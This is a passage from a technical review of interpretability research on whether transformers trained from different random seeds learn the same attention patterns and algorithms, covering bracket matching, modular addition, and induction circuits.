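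In a larger study, *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 transformers to judge whether a string of brackets is correct. They chose training strings on which two rules give the same answers. The first rule checks only that there are as many opening as closing brackets, and the second also checks the nesting. All the models reached at least 99 percent accuracy on new strings of the same kind. But on strings such as ) ) ( (, which have equal numbers but wrong nesting, some models followed the first rule and others the second.

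The seed, the number of layers and weight decay, a penalty on large weights, all affected which rule a model learned. Models with two or three layers learned either rule. None of the one-layer models learned to check the nesting, and all of those trained with weight decay counted brackets. Without weight decay, some one-layer models judged the unfamiliar strings by their first bracket alone. Li and colleagues' models had two or four heads per layer, so they don't directly test what one-head models do. But the researchers could usually predict a model's rule from its attention on ordinary strings. So two bracket models with different attention patterns may have learned different rules that give different answers only on unusual strings. The models of Wen and colleagues could differ in the same way.

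### Later models with stack-like attention

Two later studies also used two layers with one head each, but a harder language with 20 bracket types and a maximum depth of ten. Both found the stack-like pattern that was rare in Wen and colleagues' models.

Friedman and colleagues trained models from three random seeds on 200,000 strings. In the models they examined, the first head attended broadly and the second attended most to the last unmatched opening bracket, much as in Yao and colleagues' construction. Replacing the second head's pattern with one that put all the weight on the highest-scoring position made little difference, except on strings nested more deeply than the training data. Accuracy on those deeper strings was only about 75 percent, so these models hadn't learned a fully general rule either.

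In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) found that the second head put at least 98 percent of its attention weight on the last unmatched opening bracket, compared with about 1.3 percent under uniform attention. They then blocked attention to that position in four models trained on harder languages. Accuracy on brackets at least ten positions from their partners fell by about 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points when they blocked a random position, so these models relied on the stack-like pattern.

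The number of bracket types may explain why the studies disagree. The uniform solution described above needs a separate direction in the embedding for each combination of type and depth. Two types and a depth of four need 8 directions, which fit easily in the 50-number embeddings of Wen and colleagues. Twenty types and a depth of ten need 200, too many for the exact solution to fit in the embeddings of Friedman and colleagues (32 numbers) or Sharma and colleagues (16 to 64). A head that picks out one bracket has to pass on only one type at a time. The largest language that Wen and colleagues tried, with three types and a depth of eight, needs only 24 directions, and the second-layer patterns there still varied widely.

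String length could matter too. Sharma and colleagues' training strings averaged 147 tokens, so matched pairs need to cancel more exactly. Training many seeds while changing only the number of types, and then only the length, would show which of the two makes the heads selective.

Few seeds support the stack-like pattern so far. Sharma and colleagues trained three additional seeds on the main task and two on a harder version, and call the mechanism stable across seeds. The results for four harder languages add little evidence of stability, because the training table lists the same seed for all of them, although the text describes their starting weights as independent. A model trained from one further seed was about as accurate as the others, but its first head specialised instead of its second.

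Sharma and colleagues found something similar when they trained the same architecture to match English verbs to their subjects, using four seeds. All four models were more than 99 percent accurate. In three, blocking the second head's attention from the verb to the subject reduced accuracy to chance. The fourth also used its first head, and its accuracy collapsed only when both were blocked. With two layers, the seed can affect which heads do the matching even when the task strongly favours selective attention.

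## The view that runs share a computation and not an attention pattern

The third view is that the activations or the algorithm are stable across seeds, but different attention patterns can produce them. The evidence comes from comparisons of activations and from models that do modular addition, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Most of these models have several heads, so they are only indirect evidence about one-head models.

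### Extracting an algorithmic core

Schiffman looks for what he calls an algorithmic core, a small set of directions in the activations that is both sufficient and necessary for the task. The method first records a layer's activations for many inputs and subtracts the average, which gives a table H with one row per input. For each input, it also computes the Jacobian, a table of how much each output score would change if each activation changed slightly. Stacking the Jacobians gives J. The next step is a singular value decomposition of the product:

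H Jᵀ = U Σ Vᵀ

Large singular values of the product H Jᵀ correspond to directions in which the activations both vary across inputs and affect the output. For example, suppose a layer has three activations. The first varies but doesn't affect the output, so its column in J is zero. The second would affect the output but never varies, so its column in H is zero. Only the third, which does both, contributes to H Jᵀ.

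Schiffman keeps the first r columns of U, written U_r, and defines the core as the space spanned by the columns of HᵀU_r. If the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span this space, P = QQᵀ projects any activation vector h onto the core. The ablation test replaces h either with Ph, which keeps only the core and should leave the model working, or with h − Ph, which removes the core and should reduce accuracy to chance.

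The clearest test used the three one-layer models whose canonical correlations were mentioned earlier. They learned to predict the next symbol in sequences made from four symbols arranged in a ring. At each step, the sequence repeats its current symbol with probability 0.75 or moves to the next one in the ring with probability 0.25, so no model can be right more than 75 percent of the time on average. All three models reached 74.8 percent accuracy, both in full and with only a three-dimensional core. Without the core, accuracy fell to between 24 and 26 percent, about chance.

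The weights of the three models had almost no similarity, and the angles between their cores ranged from 76 to 89 degrees. The three canonical correlations for each pair of models were 0.999, 0.999 and between 0.93 and 0.96, which average about 0.98, slightly below the figure of about 0.99 that Schiffman reports.

Schiffman also fitted a matrix A that predicts the core's next state from its current one, z_{t+1} ≈ A z_t. The eigenvalues of A describe how it stretches and rotates the state, and they don't depend on the choice of coordinates. In all three models, the eigenvalues were 0.75 ± 0.25i and about 0.5, the same as those of the process that generated the sequences.

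These results would be expected even if each model only looked up the current symbol, which is enough to solve the task because the next symbol depends only on the current one. Suppose the core maps the four symbols to four points in three-dimensional space that don't all lie in one plane. Once centred, any two such sets of points are related by a linear map, so their canonical correlations must be 1. The best-fitting A must also have the eigenvalues of the process, wherever the points are. The results therefore show that each model isolates the current symbol in three dimensions, but not that it carries out the process internally.

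The experiment also can't show whether attention patterns agree. Schiffman doesn't say how many heads these models have, and he doesn't compare their attention patterns. The direct path already carries the current symbol to the output, so a head could attend almost anywhere without reducing accuracy.

Control experiments with 12 seeds show which of the correlations are informative:

| Three-dimensional space | First correlation | Second | Third |
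|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions in trained models | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.16 |
| Cores of untrained models | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.45 |
| Cores of trained models | – | – | 0.95 |

Only the third correlation clearly separates trained cores from the controls. The ablation results are stronger, because removing three directions reduced accuracy to chance in all 12 seeds. This raises the lower bound on the share of seeds with such a core from 37 to 78 percent.

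Schiffman also applied the method to six language models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. In each, a single direction controlled whether the model preferred a singular or a plural verb, and reversing the activations along it reversed the preference. Positions along this direction correlated at 0.62 to 0.94 between models from different families. The correlations stayed positive after Schiffman controlled for whether the nouns in the sentence were singular or plural. Comparing this one direction is much easier than matching attention heads between models.

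### Runs that match after a rotation

McCann claims more specifically that the activations of two runs differ mainly by a rotation. A rotation preserves distances and angles, so this is stricter agreement than a high canonical correlation, which allows any invertible linear change.

McCann tested the claim on the bracket models with two layers of four heads, and on nine seeds of Pythia-70m, a language model with 70 million parameters. In the main group of five bracket models, four used the first one's trained input and output weights, which McCann froze. Another five bracket models started independently.

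The test uses sparse autoencoders, small networks that describe activations as combinations of a few features. An autoencoder's encoder detects the features, and its decoder rebuilds the activations from them. When McCann applied an autoencoder trained on one seed to another seed's activations, it did worse than always predicting the average. He then took activations X and Y from the two seeds on the same inputs and computed the rotation that brings them closest together:

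XᵀY = U Σ Vᵀ, R = U Vᵀ

After this rotation, the autoencoder explained 97 to 99 percent of the variance in the bracket models and 85 to 99 percent in Pythia, within 2.5 percentage points of its performance on its own seed.

The rotations also looked random. For a rotation R in d dimensions, the squared distance from the identity matrix is 2d − 2·trace(R), and the trace of a random rotation is close to zero. A random rotation should therefore be about √(2d) from the identity, or 32 for Pythia's 512 dimensions, and the measured distances were within 0.1 percent of this. But about 98 percent of the decoder's feature directions had a close match in the other seed before any rotation, which McCann calls a puzzle, since a random rotation in 512 dimensions should leave very few directions aligned.

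Rotating a model's whole internal space leaves its attention patterns unchanged, so the rotation result doesn't show that the patterns differ. Such a rotation also wouldn't change the effect of removing a given head. But when McCann used one bracket model to predict the effects of removing parts of another, the correlation was only 0.52 to 0.69, so the models probably differ in more than their coordinates.

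McCann decided against comparing attention patterns because matching weights would already imply matching patterns. The weights didn't match, however, so whether the patterns match remains open.

### Two ways to add on a circle

Modular addition is the best-known case in which researchers disagree about whether different runs learn the same algorithm. The model receives two numbers a and b and must output the remainder when a + b is divided by p. With p = 12, for example, 10 + 3 gives 1, as on a clock face.

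Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, studied one-layer transformers with four heads and p = 59. In the models they analysed, the embeddings place the numbers on circles:

E_a = (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/p

The whole number k is the frequency. It sets how many steps around the circle separate one number from the next.

In the clock algorithm, which Nanda and colleagues had described earlier, the model adds the two angles. This requires multiplication:

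cos w(a + b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

A similar formula gives the sine. Attention can multiply because it scales a value vector by a weight that also depends on the tokens. The score for each candidate answer c is then cos w(a + b − c), which is highest when c is the correct answer.

Uniform attention has fixed weights, so it can only average the two embeddings. To see what the average contains, let m = w(a + b)/2 and d = w(a − b)/2, so that wa = m + d and wb = m − d. Then

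(cos(m + d) + cos(m − d))/2 = cos d · cos m

(sin(m + d) + sin(m − d))/2 = cos d · sin m

and the average of the embeddings is

cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The direction of this vector depends on the sum a + b, and its length depends on the difference a − b. So all pairs whose sums have the same remainder lie on one line through the centre of the circle. Zhong and colleagues call this the pizza algorithm because the regions around these lines look like pizza slices.

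On a 12-hour clock with k = 1, each number is 30 degrees from the next. Both pairs in this table add up to 1, which is at 30 degrees:

| Pair | w(a + b)/2 | cos(w(a − b)/2) | Average vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 3 | 195° | −0.26 | Length 0.26, pointing to 15° |
| 6 and 7 | 195° | 0.97 | Length 0.97, pointing to 195° |

The two vectors point in opposite directions, but doubling either angle gives 30 degrees, since 390 and 30 degrees are the same. The multilayer perceptron after the head has to do this doubling. One way is to use the approximation

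|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t

because a perceptron with ReLU neurons, which turn negative inputs into zero, can easily compute absolute values. The resulting score for each candidate c is |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos w(a + b − c). This is the clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart the two inputs are.

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, explain how the trained perceptron doubles the angle. They studied models with four heads and constant attention. Each neuron responds most strongly at a certain angle φ, and its effect on the output has an angle of 2φ. Adding up the neurons approximates the integral

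∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos w(a + b − c)

taken once around the circle, with each neuron supplying one thin rectangle under the curve. Yip and colleagues worked this out on one model and confirmed it on 150 more.

The pizza algorithm works poorly for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On the 12-hour clock, the points for 2 and 8 average to zero, and so do the points for 3 and 9, although the two sums differ. With 59 numbers there are no exact opposites, but the points closest to opposite still average to a vector only 0.027 long. Using several frequencies helps, because numbers that are opposite at one frequency usually aren't at another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of a pizza model's embedding, the model was right on 32.8 percent of inputs, compared with 91.4 percent when they kept three.

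### How attention, width and seed affect the result

To find out when each algorithm appears, Zhong and colleagues mixed learned attention with constant attention. Write M for the attention pattern, J for a matrix of ones, and α for a setting they call the attention rate:

M′ = αM + (1 − α)J

The model has ordinary attention at α = 1 and constant attention at α = 0. The experiments used many models trained with random values of α, some with width 128 and others with widths from 32 to 512.

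They classified the runs with two measures. Gradient symmetry is the cosine similarity between an output score's sensitivities to the two embeddings, and it should be 100 percent if the model simply adds the embeddings. Distance irrelevance compares how much the correct answer's score varies among pairs with the same difference a − b with how much it varies overall. A value near 0 means the difference determines the score, as in the pizza algorithm.

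| Example model | Gradient symmetry | Distance irrelevance |
|---|---|---|
| Constant attention (pizza) | 99.4% | 0.17 |
| Learned attention (clock) | 33.4% | 0.85 |

At a width of 128, models switched from pizza to clock as the attention rate increased. Wider models switched only at higher attention rates, which Zhong and colleagues attribute to the wider models' more capable linear layers. At a width of 1,024, the researchers found a pizza model even with ordinary attention, though only after several tries. Some models near the boundary between pizza and clock seem to use the clock algorithm at some frequencies and the pizza algorithm at others.

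Zhong and colleagues limited their main comparison to the 34 percent of accurate one-layer models whose embeddings met the definition of a circle. The definition is strict, so it may have excluded some models whose components simply mixed two frequencies. Other excluded models had embeddings shaped like lines or more complicated curves.

Models with constant attention have the same attention pattern by design, so different seeds can only change other things. One of these is the set of frequencies the model uses. The pizza model that Zhong and colleagues analysed used 17, 3 and 44. For p = 59 there are 29 distinct frequencies, because k and 59 − k give the same circle in opposite directions. If each run's three frequencies were drawn at random from these 29, two runs would share none about 71 percent of the time.

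Schiffman found that the frequencies differed across three runs of a two-layer model trained on addition with p = 53. When the models began to generalise, after about 800 passes through the training data, each model's core contained rotations that turned the representation of one answer into that of the next. The speeds of these rotations correspond to the frequencies.

With further training and continued weight decay, the cores grew from about 15 to 50 dimensions, and the number of rotations approached the maximum of 26. Runs that started with different frequencies could therefore end up sharing most of them. But almost any arrangement of 53 answers in 50 dimensions would give close to 26 rotations, so the count at this stage is weak evidence about the algorithm.

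### Whether the clock and the pizza are one algorithm

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that both are versions of a more general method. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. In the networks, each frequency arranges the numbers in a different order around a circle, and a neuron responds to the numbers on one arc. Combining arcs from several frequencies identifies the answer.

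On this view, the choice of frequencies hardly matters. A theorem of McCracken and colleagues implies that, for 59 numbers (p = 59), four random frequencies have at least a 50% chance of making the right answer outscore every other answer by more than a tenth of its own score. They also found that the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of p, both in transformers with constant or learned attention and in networks without attention. They still allowed that the clock and the pizza could be different ways to carry out the method.

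Several of the same researchers went further in December 2025. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, claim that models with learned attention use the pizza algorithm too, and that the clock doesn't arise in ordinary training. Their argument starts from the input to a neuron in the perceptron, which they model as

cos(wa + φ_L) + cos(wb + φ_R)

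If the two phases φ_L and φ_R are equal for every neuron, the inputs to all neurons of one frequency depend on two numbers, cos wa + cos wb and sin wa + sin wb. These are the coordinates of the pizza's average vector, apart from a factor of 2. If the phases differ, the inputs depend on cos wa, sin wa, cos wb and sin wb separately, and the representation has the shape of a torus, the surface of a ring. Neither case allows the clock, which requires the product of a term for a and a term for b, because the inputs contain only sums of such terms. The mathematical result therefore rules out the clock by assuming that neurons have this form, and the case against the clock depends on whether trained neurons do.

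McCracken and colleagues found that runs usually share a computation in the first layer. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues examined one clock model and one pizza model that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both, two components explained more than 99 percent of the variation in the inputs to neurons that share a frequency.

They then trained 703 new networks (the paper is inconsistent about whether this is the total or the number for each architecture) and recorded which pair of inputs activated each neuron most. The distributions of these pairs for networks with learned and constant attention were 0.024 apart, on a measure that gives 0 for identical distributions. Each was 0.10 to 0.12 from the distribution for networks that add the embeddings without attention.

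There is also reason to doubt that attention could produce the clock's angle by itself. If the two inputs are equal and we leave position aside, both tokens have the same value vector, so with any weights that sum to 1, the output is that same vector. The output then goes around the circle once as the input runs through all the numbers, while the clock's angle has to go around twice. More heads don't help, because each has the same limit. The perceptron therefore has to do the doubling, unless position vectors make up the difference or the embedding already contains the doubled frequency.

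Yip and colleagues help explain why a pizza model can look like a clock. Their models' output scores were closer to the clock's formula than to the pizza's, because the models also used a frequency at twice each main one. Numbers on opposite sides of the circle at the main frequency are in the same place at the doubled frequency. The doubled frequency therefore covers the cases where the pizza algorithm fails, and it makes the scores depend less on the difference a − b. A high distance irrelevance is therefore not conclusive evidence of a clock.

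Zhong and colleagues' clock model has low gradient symmetry, which is harder to reconcile with a single algorithm, since a model that only added the two embeddings would score 100 percent. The new networks were also trained with much weaker weight decay and had twice as many neurons in the perceptron as Zhong and colleagues' standard models. If more capable linear layers favour the pizza, as Zhong and colleagues suggest, the extra neurons could have made clocks rarer. There is good evidence that learned attention often leads to a pizza-like representation, but it doesn't rule out the clock under other settings.

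### What would count against a shared computation

Whether two runs share a computation depends heavily on how much we allow them to differ. McCracken and colleagues compare neurons of different frequencies by renaming the numbers. If we call each number n by the name 3n (mod 59), a neuron with frequency 3 becomes a neuron with frequency 1, and addition still works under the new names. So two runs that each use a single frequency are the same up to a renaming, and their attention patterns might match after the renaming even if they differ on the same input.

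With three frequencies per run, one renaming usually isn't enough. If the frequencies are random, the share of matching pairs rises steeply as the standard loosens:

| What has to match | Share of pairs that match |
|---|---|
| The same three frequencies | 1 in 3,654 |
| The same three after one renaming of the numbers | 1 in 126 |
| Each frequency after its own renaming | All |

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also loosen the standard by counting the pizza and the torus as the same kind of solution. Their reason is that the pizza's two coordinates are sums of the torus's four. But those four coordinates are just the two embeddings side by side, so any representation that combines the embeddings linearly would qualify. A clock would still be evidence against their claim, and so would an accurate model whose embeddings don't form circles.

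Two accurate runs may have similar activations near the output even if they compute the answer differently. Just before the unembedding, a sorting model has to represent the next number, whether its head attends evenly or follows the next-larger pattern. Researchers could check this by comparing the cores of two models known to work differently. If those cores are as strongly correlated as the cores of two seeds, the correlation between seeds doesn't show that they share an algorithm.

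Transferring a step of the computation from one model to another is more demanding. Schiffman did this with language models and sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". In one model, he fitted a linear map from the core at the repeated name to the core at the last word, then applied the map to another model. When he replaced the second model's core activations at the repeated name with those from a sentence that repeated the other name, the transferred map predicted an average of 60 percent of the change at the last word. The second model's own map predicted 77 percent, and a transferred map with shuffled alignment predicted none.

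A similar transfer between one-head models would test the third view directly, provided the task needs the head. Schiffman's ring of symbols could be changed so that the next symbol depends on the symbol two places back, which the direct path can't supply. If the attention patterns differed between seeds but the transferred step still worked, the runs would share a computation without sharing a pattern. A failed transfer between accurate runs would be evidence that they had learned different computations.

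## Why training settles on one pattern or on several

Separate runs may end with the same attention pattern because only one pattern works well for the task, so every successful run has to find it. Or several patterns may work, but training leads to the same one each time. In the first case, successful runs should still agree under a new optimiser or larger starting weights, while in the second they may not. For example, small changes to the starting weights altered how many heads the sorting models of Gatmiry and colleagues relied on.

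Researchers can test whether a task requires selective attention by replacing the learned attention with something simpler and training the rest of the model. Wen and colleagues did this for bracket matching and found that uniform attention was enough. Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, replaced attention in two-layer models with a plain sum over the tokens so far. The models' accuracy was 97 percent at judging whether brackets balance, but only 26 percent at adding ten-digit numbers and 18 percent at a lookup task. Ordinary two-layer models reached 100 percent on both of the latter tasks. So, at least in models of this size, bracket balancing hardly needs selective attention, while the other two tasks do. This doesn't show that only one selective pattern would work for those two.

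### A task with one relevant token

Marion, Berthier and colleagues, in *Attention layers provably solve single-location regression*, analyse a task in which a single token determines the answer. The input is a sequence of L tokens, each a list of d random numbers. One of them, at a random position J, sets the output:

Y = X_J · v* + noise

The relevant token has an average of √(d/2) · k*, and all the others average zero. The model doesn't know k* or v*, which are perpendicular vectors of length 1. It has to learn k* to find the relevant token, and v* to read the answer from it. Its prediction is

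Σ_ℓ erf(λ X_ℓ · k) (X_ℓ · v)

where erf is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1, and λ sets how sharply it rises. The vector k does the job of the query-key matrix, and v does the job of the output-value matrix. The formula describes one attention head with erf in place of the softmax. This makes the mathematics easier because each token's weight no longer depends on the other tokens.

Uniform attention fails at this task because it makes the prediction a linear function of the tokens. Marion and colleagues calculate how well the best linear function does. With ten tokens, equally likely positions and a variance of 1/2 in the relevant token, it removes only about 5 percent of the avoidable error of a model that always answers zero. With k = k* and v = v*, the error instead approaches the noise level as d grows, provided L grows more slowly than d and λ is chosen suitably.

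The main theorem concerns gradient descent on the expected error, with k and v rescaled to length 1 after every step. It covers starting points where k is perpendicular to v*, v is perpendicular to k*, and k and v are perpendicular to each other. From such a start, training keeps these three properties, and the error depends on only two numbers, κ = k · k* and ν = v · v*. There are five points where training can come to rest:

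| κ | ν | Type of point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Lowest error |
| −1 | −1 | Lowest error |
| 1 | −1 | Highest error |
| −1 | 1 | Highest error |
| 0 | 0 | Saddle: the error falls in some directions and rises in others |

Marion and colleagues prove that with a constant λ and small enough steps, almost every one of these starts leads to one of the two points with the lowest error. A randomly chosen start has zero probability of being an exception.

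The two best points give identical predictions, because reversing both k and v changes the sign twice, but the weight on the relevant token is close to 1 at one point and close to −1 at the other. Comparing attention weights would therefore sort the seeds into two groups with opposite signs. This can't happen with a softmax head, because its weights can't be negative. If we reversed k in a softmax head, it would attend to the tokens that least resemble the relevant one.

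The theorem doesn't cover random starts. It assumes a start perpendicular to the vectors the model has yet to learn, which nobody can choose without knowing those vectors. Random starts come close to meeting this condition, because random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. With d = 400, the size used in the experiments, the dot product of two random unit vectors is typically about 0.05 in magnitude. Marion and colleagues ran training 30 times from random starts, lowering λ during training, and recovered k* and v* up to sign. With a constant λ, they did not recover them consistently. So even when a task has essentially one good solution, the training schedule can determine whether every seed reaches it.

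### A process that sets the rate of decay

The theory of optimal prediction can sometimes specify how much weight a head should give each token, as well as which token it should attend to. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, trained one-layer transformers on sequences from a process called Mess3. The process has three hidden states, and each tends to emit its own symbol. At each step, it moves to each of the other two states with probability x and otherwise stays put. The model receives only the symbols, so it has to infer the current state from them.

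Older symbols say less about the current state, since the process may have moved on. Each step multiplies a symbol's effect on the best guess by ζ = 1 − 3x. With x = 0.15, ζ is 0.55, so a symbol three places back has about 17 percent of its original effect. An ideal predictor would combine the symbols in a more complicated way, but an attention head can only add up separate contributions. The best it can do is

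guess = long-run average + Σ ζⁿ × (effect of the symbol n places back)

The head's attention weights should therefore shrink by a factor of ζ for each step back. Piotrowski and colleagues found this decay in a one-head model trained with x = 0.15, where the symbols themselves hardly affected the weights. The perceptron after the head then turned the sum into something close to the ideal guess.

The weights in each row must also sum to 1. One way to satisfy both requirements is to give the current position a weight of 1 − ζ, multiply by ζ for each step back, and give the first position the remainder. At the fourth position, with ζ = 0.55, the weights from first to last are 0.17, 0.14, 0.25 and 0.45. The first symbol then gets slightly too much attention, but a shorter value vector can correct for that. Piotrowski and colleagues observed both the extra attention and the shorter vector.

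The equations don't fix the whole pattern, though, because the direct path also carries the current symbol. A head can attend too much to the current position if the direct path subtracts the excess. Weights of 0.07, 0.06, 0.11 and 0.76 would give the same result with longer value vectors and an adjustment at the first position. The decay between earlier positions is the same, but the squared distance between the two rows is 0.13. In the trained model, the direct path contributed little, which fits the first row better. If other seeds also ended near the first row, the task alone wouldn't explain it. Piotrowski and colleagues write that why gradient descent converges on these circuits is still an open question.

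When x is above 1/3, ζ is negative, so a symbol's effect switches sign at every step. One head can't reproduce this, because its attention weights are never negative and its value vector for a symbol is the same at every distance. A one-head model trained on this case learned an incomplete solution and predicted less well. Adding a second head fixed the problem. One head supplied the positive contributions and the other supplied the negative ones.

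Simplex, the research organisation where several of these researchers work, also published predictions about a harder case before running the experiment. The model would see two independent Mess3 processes at once, with each token giving a symbol from both. The predictions depend on the two values of ζ:

| ζ of the two processes | Heads needed | Division of work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.7 | 1 | One pattern, 0.7ⁿ, serves both |
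| 0.7 and 0.3 | 2 | One head for each rate of decay |
| 0.7 and −0.3 | 3 | One head for 0.7, two for the alternating process |
| 0.7 and −0.7 | 2 | One head for even distances, one for odd |

The last case needs fewer heads than the third because 0.7ⁿ and (−0.7)ⁿ differ only in sign, and only at odd distances. The second head's value vectors can supply that sign.

The single-process results show that one head can learn the predicted decay, which supports the idea behind the first row. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) reports that when data has several independent parts, transformers represent them in perpendicular subspaces of the residual stream. This finding is about where the model stores information, not where its heads attend, so it doesn't confirm or rule out the predicted patterns or numbers of heads.

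### When the starting weights decide

*Max-Margin Token Selection in Attention Mechanism* (Tarzanagh et al., 2023) gives a more general theory of which token a head comes to prefer. It studies a head in which training changes only a vector p. The attention score of token t is the dot product of p and the token's key k_t. The value weights stay fixed, so each token has a fixed benefit, meaning how much attending to it improves the output. The loss always falls as the average benefit, weighted by attention, rises.

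Suppose that token 1 has the highest payoff. The softmax never gives it a weight of exactly 1, so training can always reduce the loss a little further by making p longer. The length of p grows without limit, but its direction settles down. It approaches the direction of the solution to this problem:

make ‖p‖ as small as possible, subject to (k₁ − k_t) · p ≥ 1 for every other token t

This is the max-margin solution, the shortest vector that puts the chosen token's score at least 1 above every other token's. For example, if k₁ − k₂ is (2, 0) and k₁ − k₃ is (0, 1), the solution is p = (0.5, 1), which puts token 1's score exactly 1 above both others. If training from two seeds favors the same token, p should therefore end up pointing in the same direction for both. Their attention patterns agree long before that, because both heads already give nearly all the weight to that token while p is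 still changing direction.

Convergence to the best token from any start requires a further assumption, such as that all the other tokens have the same payoff. Otherwise a head can settle on a token that is better than its closest competitors but not the best overall. A small example shows why. Let tokens A, B and C have keys 1, 0 and −1, and let p be a single number. The attention scores are then p, 0 and −p, so the head favours A if p is positive and C if it is negative. We can work out where training with very small steps leads from each starting value:

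| Payoffs of A, B and C | Ends at A | Ends at C |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | From every start | Never |
| 1, 0, 0.5 | From p above −1.0 | From p below −1.0 |
| 1, 0, 1 | From p above 0 | From p below 0 |

In the second row, a head that starts at p = −3 already gives C about 95 percent of the weight. Moving towards A would mean passing through B, which has a payoff of 0, so the head moves further towards C instead. But training rarely starts that far from zero. For one seed in ten to end at C, starting values with a mean of zero would need a standard deviation of about 0.8. With a more typical standard deviation of 0.02, practically every seed would end at A.

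Starting weights this small leave attention close to uniform. If one choice is better from there, training moves every run toward it despite the small random differences. In the third row of the table, A and C are equally good, so the data don't favor either direction at p = 0. The random starting sign of p determines which token a run ends at, and half the seeds end at each. Larger starting weights wouldn't change that split, but in the second row they would make the runs disagree more often.

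The max-margin result applies to a simpler situation than ordinary training, which changes the values and embeddings along with the attention scores. In ordinary training, attending to a token can make that token more useful for reducing the loss, so an early random preference can reinforce itself. Training also stops after a finite time. If the attention scores would otherwise keep growing, the slopes that Gross and colleagues found in their 151 runs may be similar partly because they trained all the models for the same length of time.

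Starting weights can also affect whether training succeeds. Makkuva and colleagues proved in 2024 that a one-layer, one-head transformer trained on Markov chains, in which the next symbol depends only on the current one, can end at the best solution or at a bad local minimum, depending on the starting weights and the chain.

A stripped-down model shows how this can happen. Suppose that a sequence contains only 0s and 1s, and that each symbol switches to the other with probability 0.8. When the current symbol is 1 instead of 0, the score for 1 relative to 0 should change by ln(1/16), or about −2.8. Let the model use the same number e to encode the current symbol and to decode its prediction. The change is then

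c = e²(1 + m)

where m is the contribution of the perceptron. The direct path alone gives e², which is never negative, so m has to fall below −1. But if e starts out small, training reduces c mainly by shrinking e. At e = 0 the model ignores the current symbol and gives both symbols a probability of 50 percent. Training stops there, because small changes in e or m no longer reduce the loss. If m starts at 0, training with very small steps reaches the right answer only when e starts above √2, about 1.41.

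The stuck runs predict worse than the others, so they are not evidence of several equally good attention patterns. A comparison of successful runs would leave them out. The chain also doesn't require attention, because the direct path and the perceptron can solve it together.

### Three places for the same circuit

The clearest case of starting weights determining which of several equally good solutions a model learns comes from models with one head per layer. In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, Musat and colleagues gave three-layer models a list of four token pairs, then repeated the first token of one pair and asked for its partner. For example, after "a b, c d, e f, g h, c", the answer is d. The tokens had no fixed partners, so memorising pairs didn't help.

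Two heads in different layers can solve this task together, in an arrangement called an induction circuit. At each position, the earlier head attends to the previous position and stores that position's token. At the final c, the later head attends to a position where the stored token is also c. That position holds d, which the head copies. A model with three layers can form this circuit from layers 1 and 2, layers 1 and 3, or layers 2 and 3.

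Musat and colleagues varied the starting values of two parameters. The first, β, sets how strongly the layer-2 head matches the current token with what layer 1 has stored. The second, β″, sets how strongly the layer-3 head matches it with what layer 2 has stored. For each seed, they drew both values at random between 0 and 0.6 and started every other trainable parameter at zero. After training, they kept only one of the three circuits at a time and called the one with the lowest loss the winner.

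| Winning circuit | Starting values that favour it |
|---|---|
| Layers 2 and 3 | Large β″ |
| Layers 1 and 3 | Larger β, although this circuit doesn't use it |
| Layers 1 and 2 | Large β and large β″, although it uses only β |

A large β″ helps the circuit in layers 1 and 2, which would not happen if the circuit with the strongest start always won. Musat and colleagues suggest that the effect is indirect. A large β″ strengthens the circuit in layers 2 and 3, which hinders the circuit in layers 1 and 3 because both need the layer-3 head. The circuit in layers 1 and 2 would then face less competition.

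The same reasoning could explain why some boundaries between the outcomes are sharper than others. The outcome changes abruptly between the circuit in layers 2 and 3 and either of the others, so near those boundaries a tiny difference in the starting values is enough to change which heads form the circuit. The boundary between the other two circuits is gradual. Both use the layer-1 head to store the previous token, and their matching steps are in different layers, so they can develop side by side.

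The experiment is better evidence of what can happen than of how often it happens in practice. After every training step, Musat and colleagues removed any change to the weights outside seven chosen directions. They also kept the output-value matrices fixed and treated W_Q and W_K as one matrix. They prove that training on the expected loss stays within a somewhat larger set of interpretable directions if it starts there. They don't prove that it moves towards this set from ordinary random weights, although their experiments suggest that it does.

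They also trained two five-layer models on a task that requires two lookups in a row, without restricting the weights. The main circuit formed in layers 1, 3 and 4 of one model and in layers 1, 2 and 3 of the other. Their accuracy was similar, at 94 and 91 percent. So a circuit's location can vary in unrestricted training too.

Comparing attention patterns layer by layer would show strong disagreement between such models, even though both contain the same kinds of head. A one-head model has no second layer for a step to move to, so the competition between induction circuits explains little about one-head models. It may help explain why bracket-matching runs disagreed more when the first layer was free to vary.

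Musat and colleagues also studied a two-layer version in which some pairs of tokens usually go together, so that the model can memorise them. The direct path learns these associations first. Once it predicts them well, they no longer provide much reason to develop the induction circuit. If f_r is the share of questions about rare tokens and f_v is the chance that a common token has an unusual partner, the training signal for the circuit shrinks to a fraction

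f_r + (1 − f_r) f_v

of its original size. This holds approximately, for a large vocabulary and a strong memorised association. If both shares are 10 percent, the fraction is 19 percent. The signal grows again if the relevant pair appears several times in the same list, roughly in proportion to the number of appearances.

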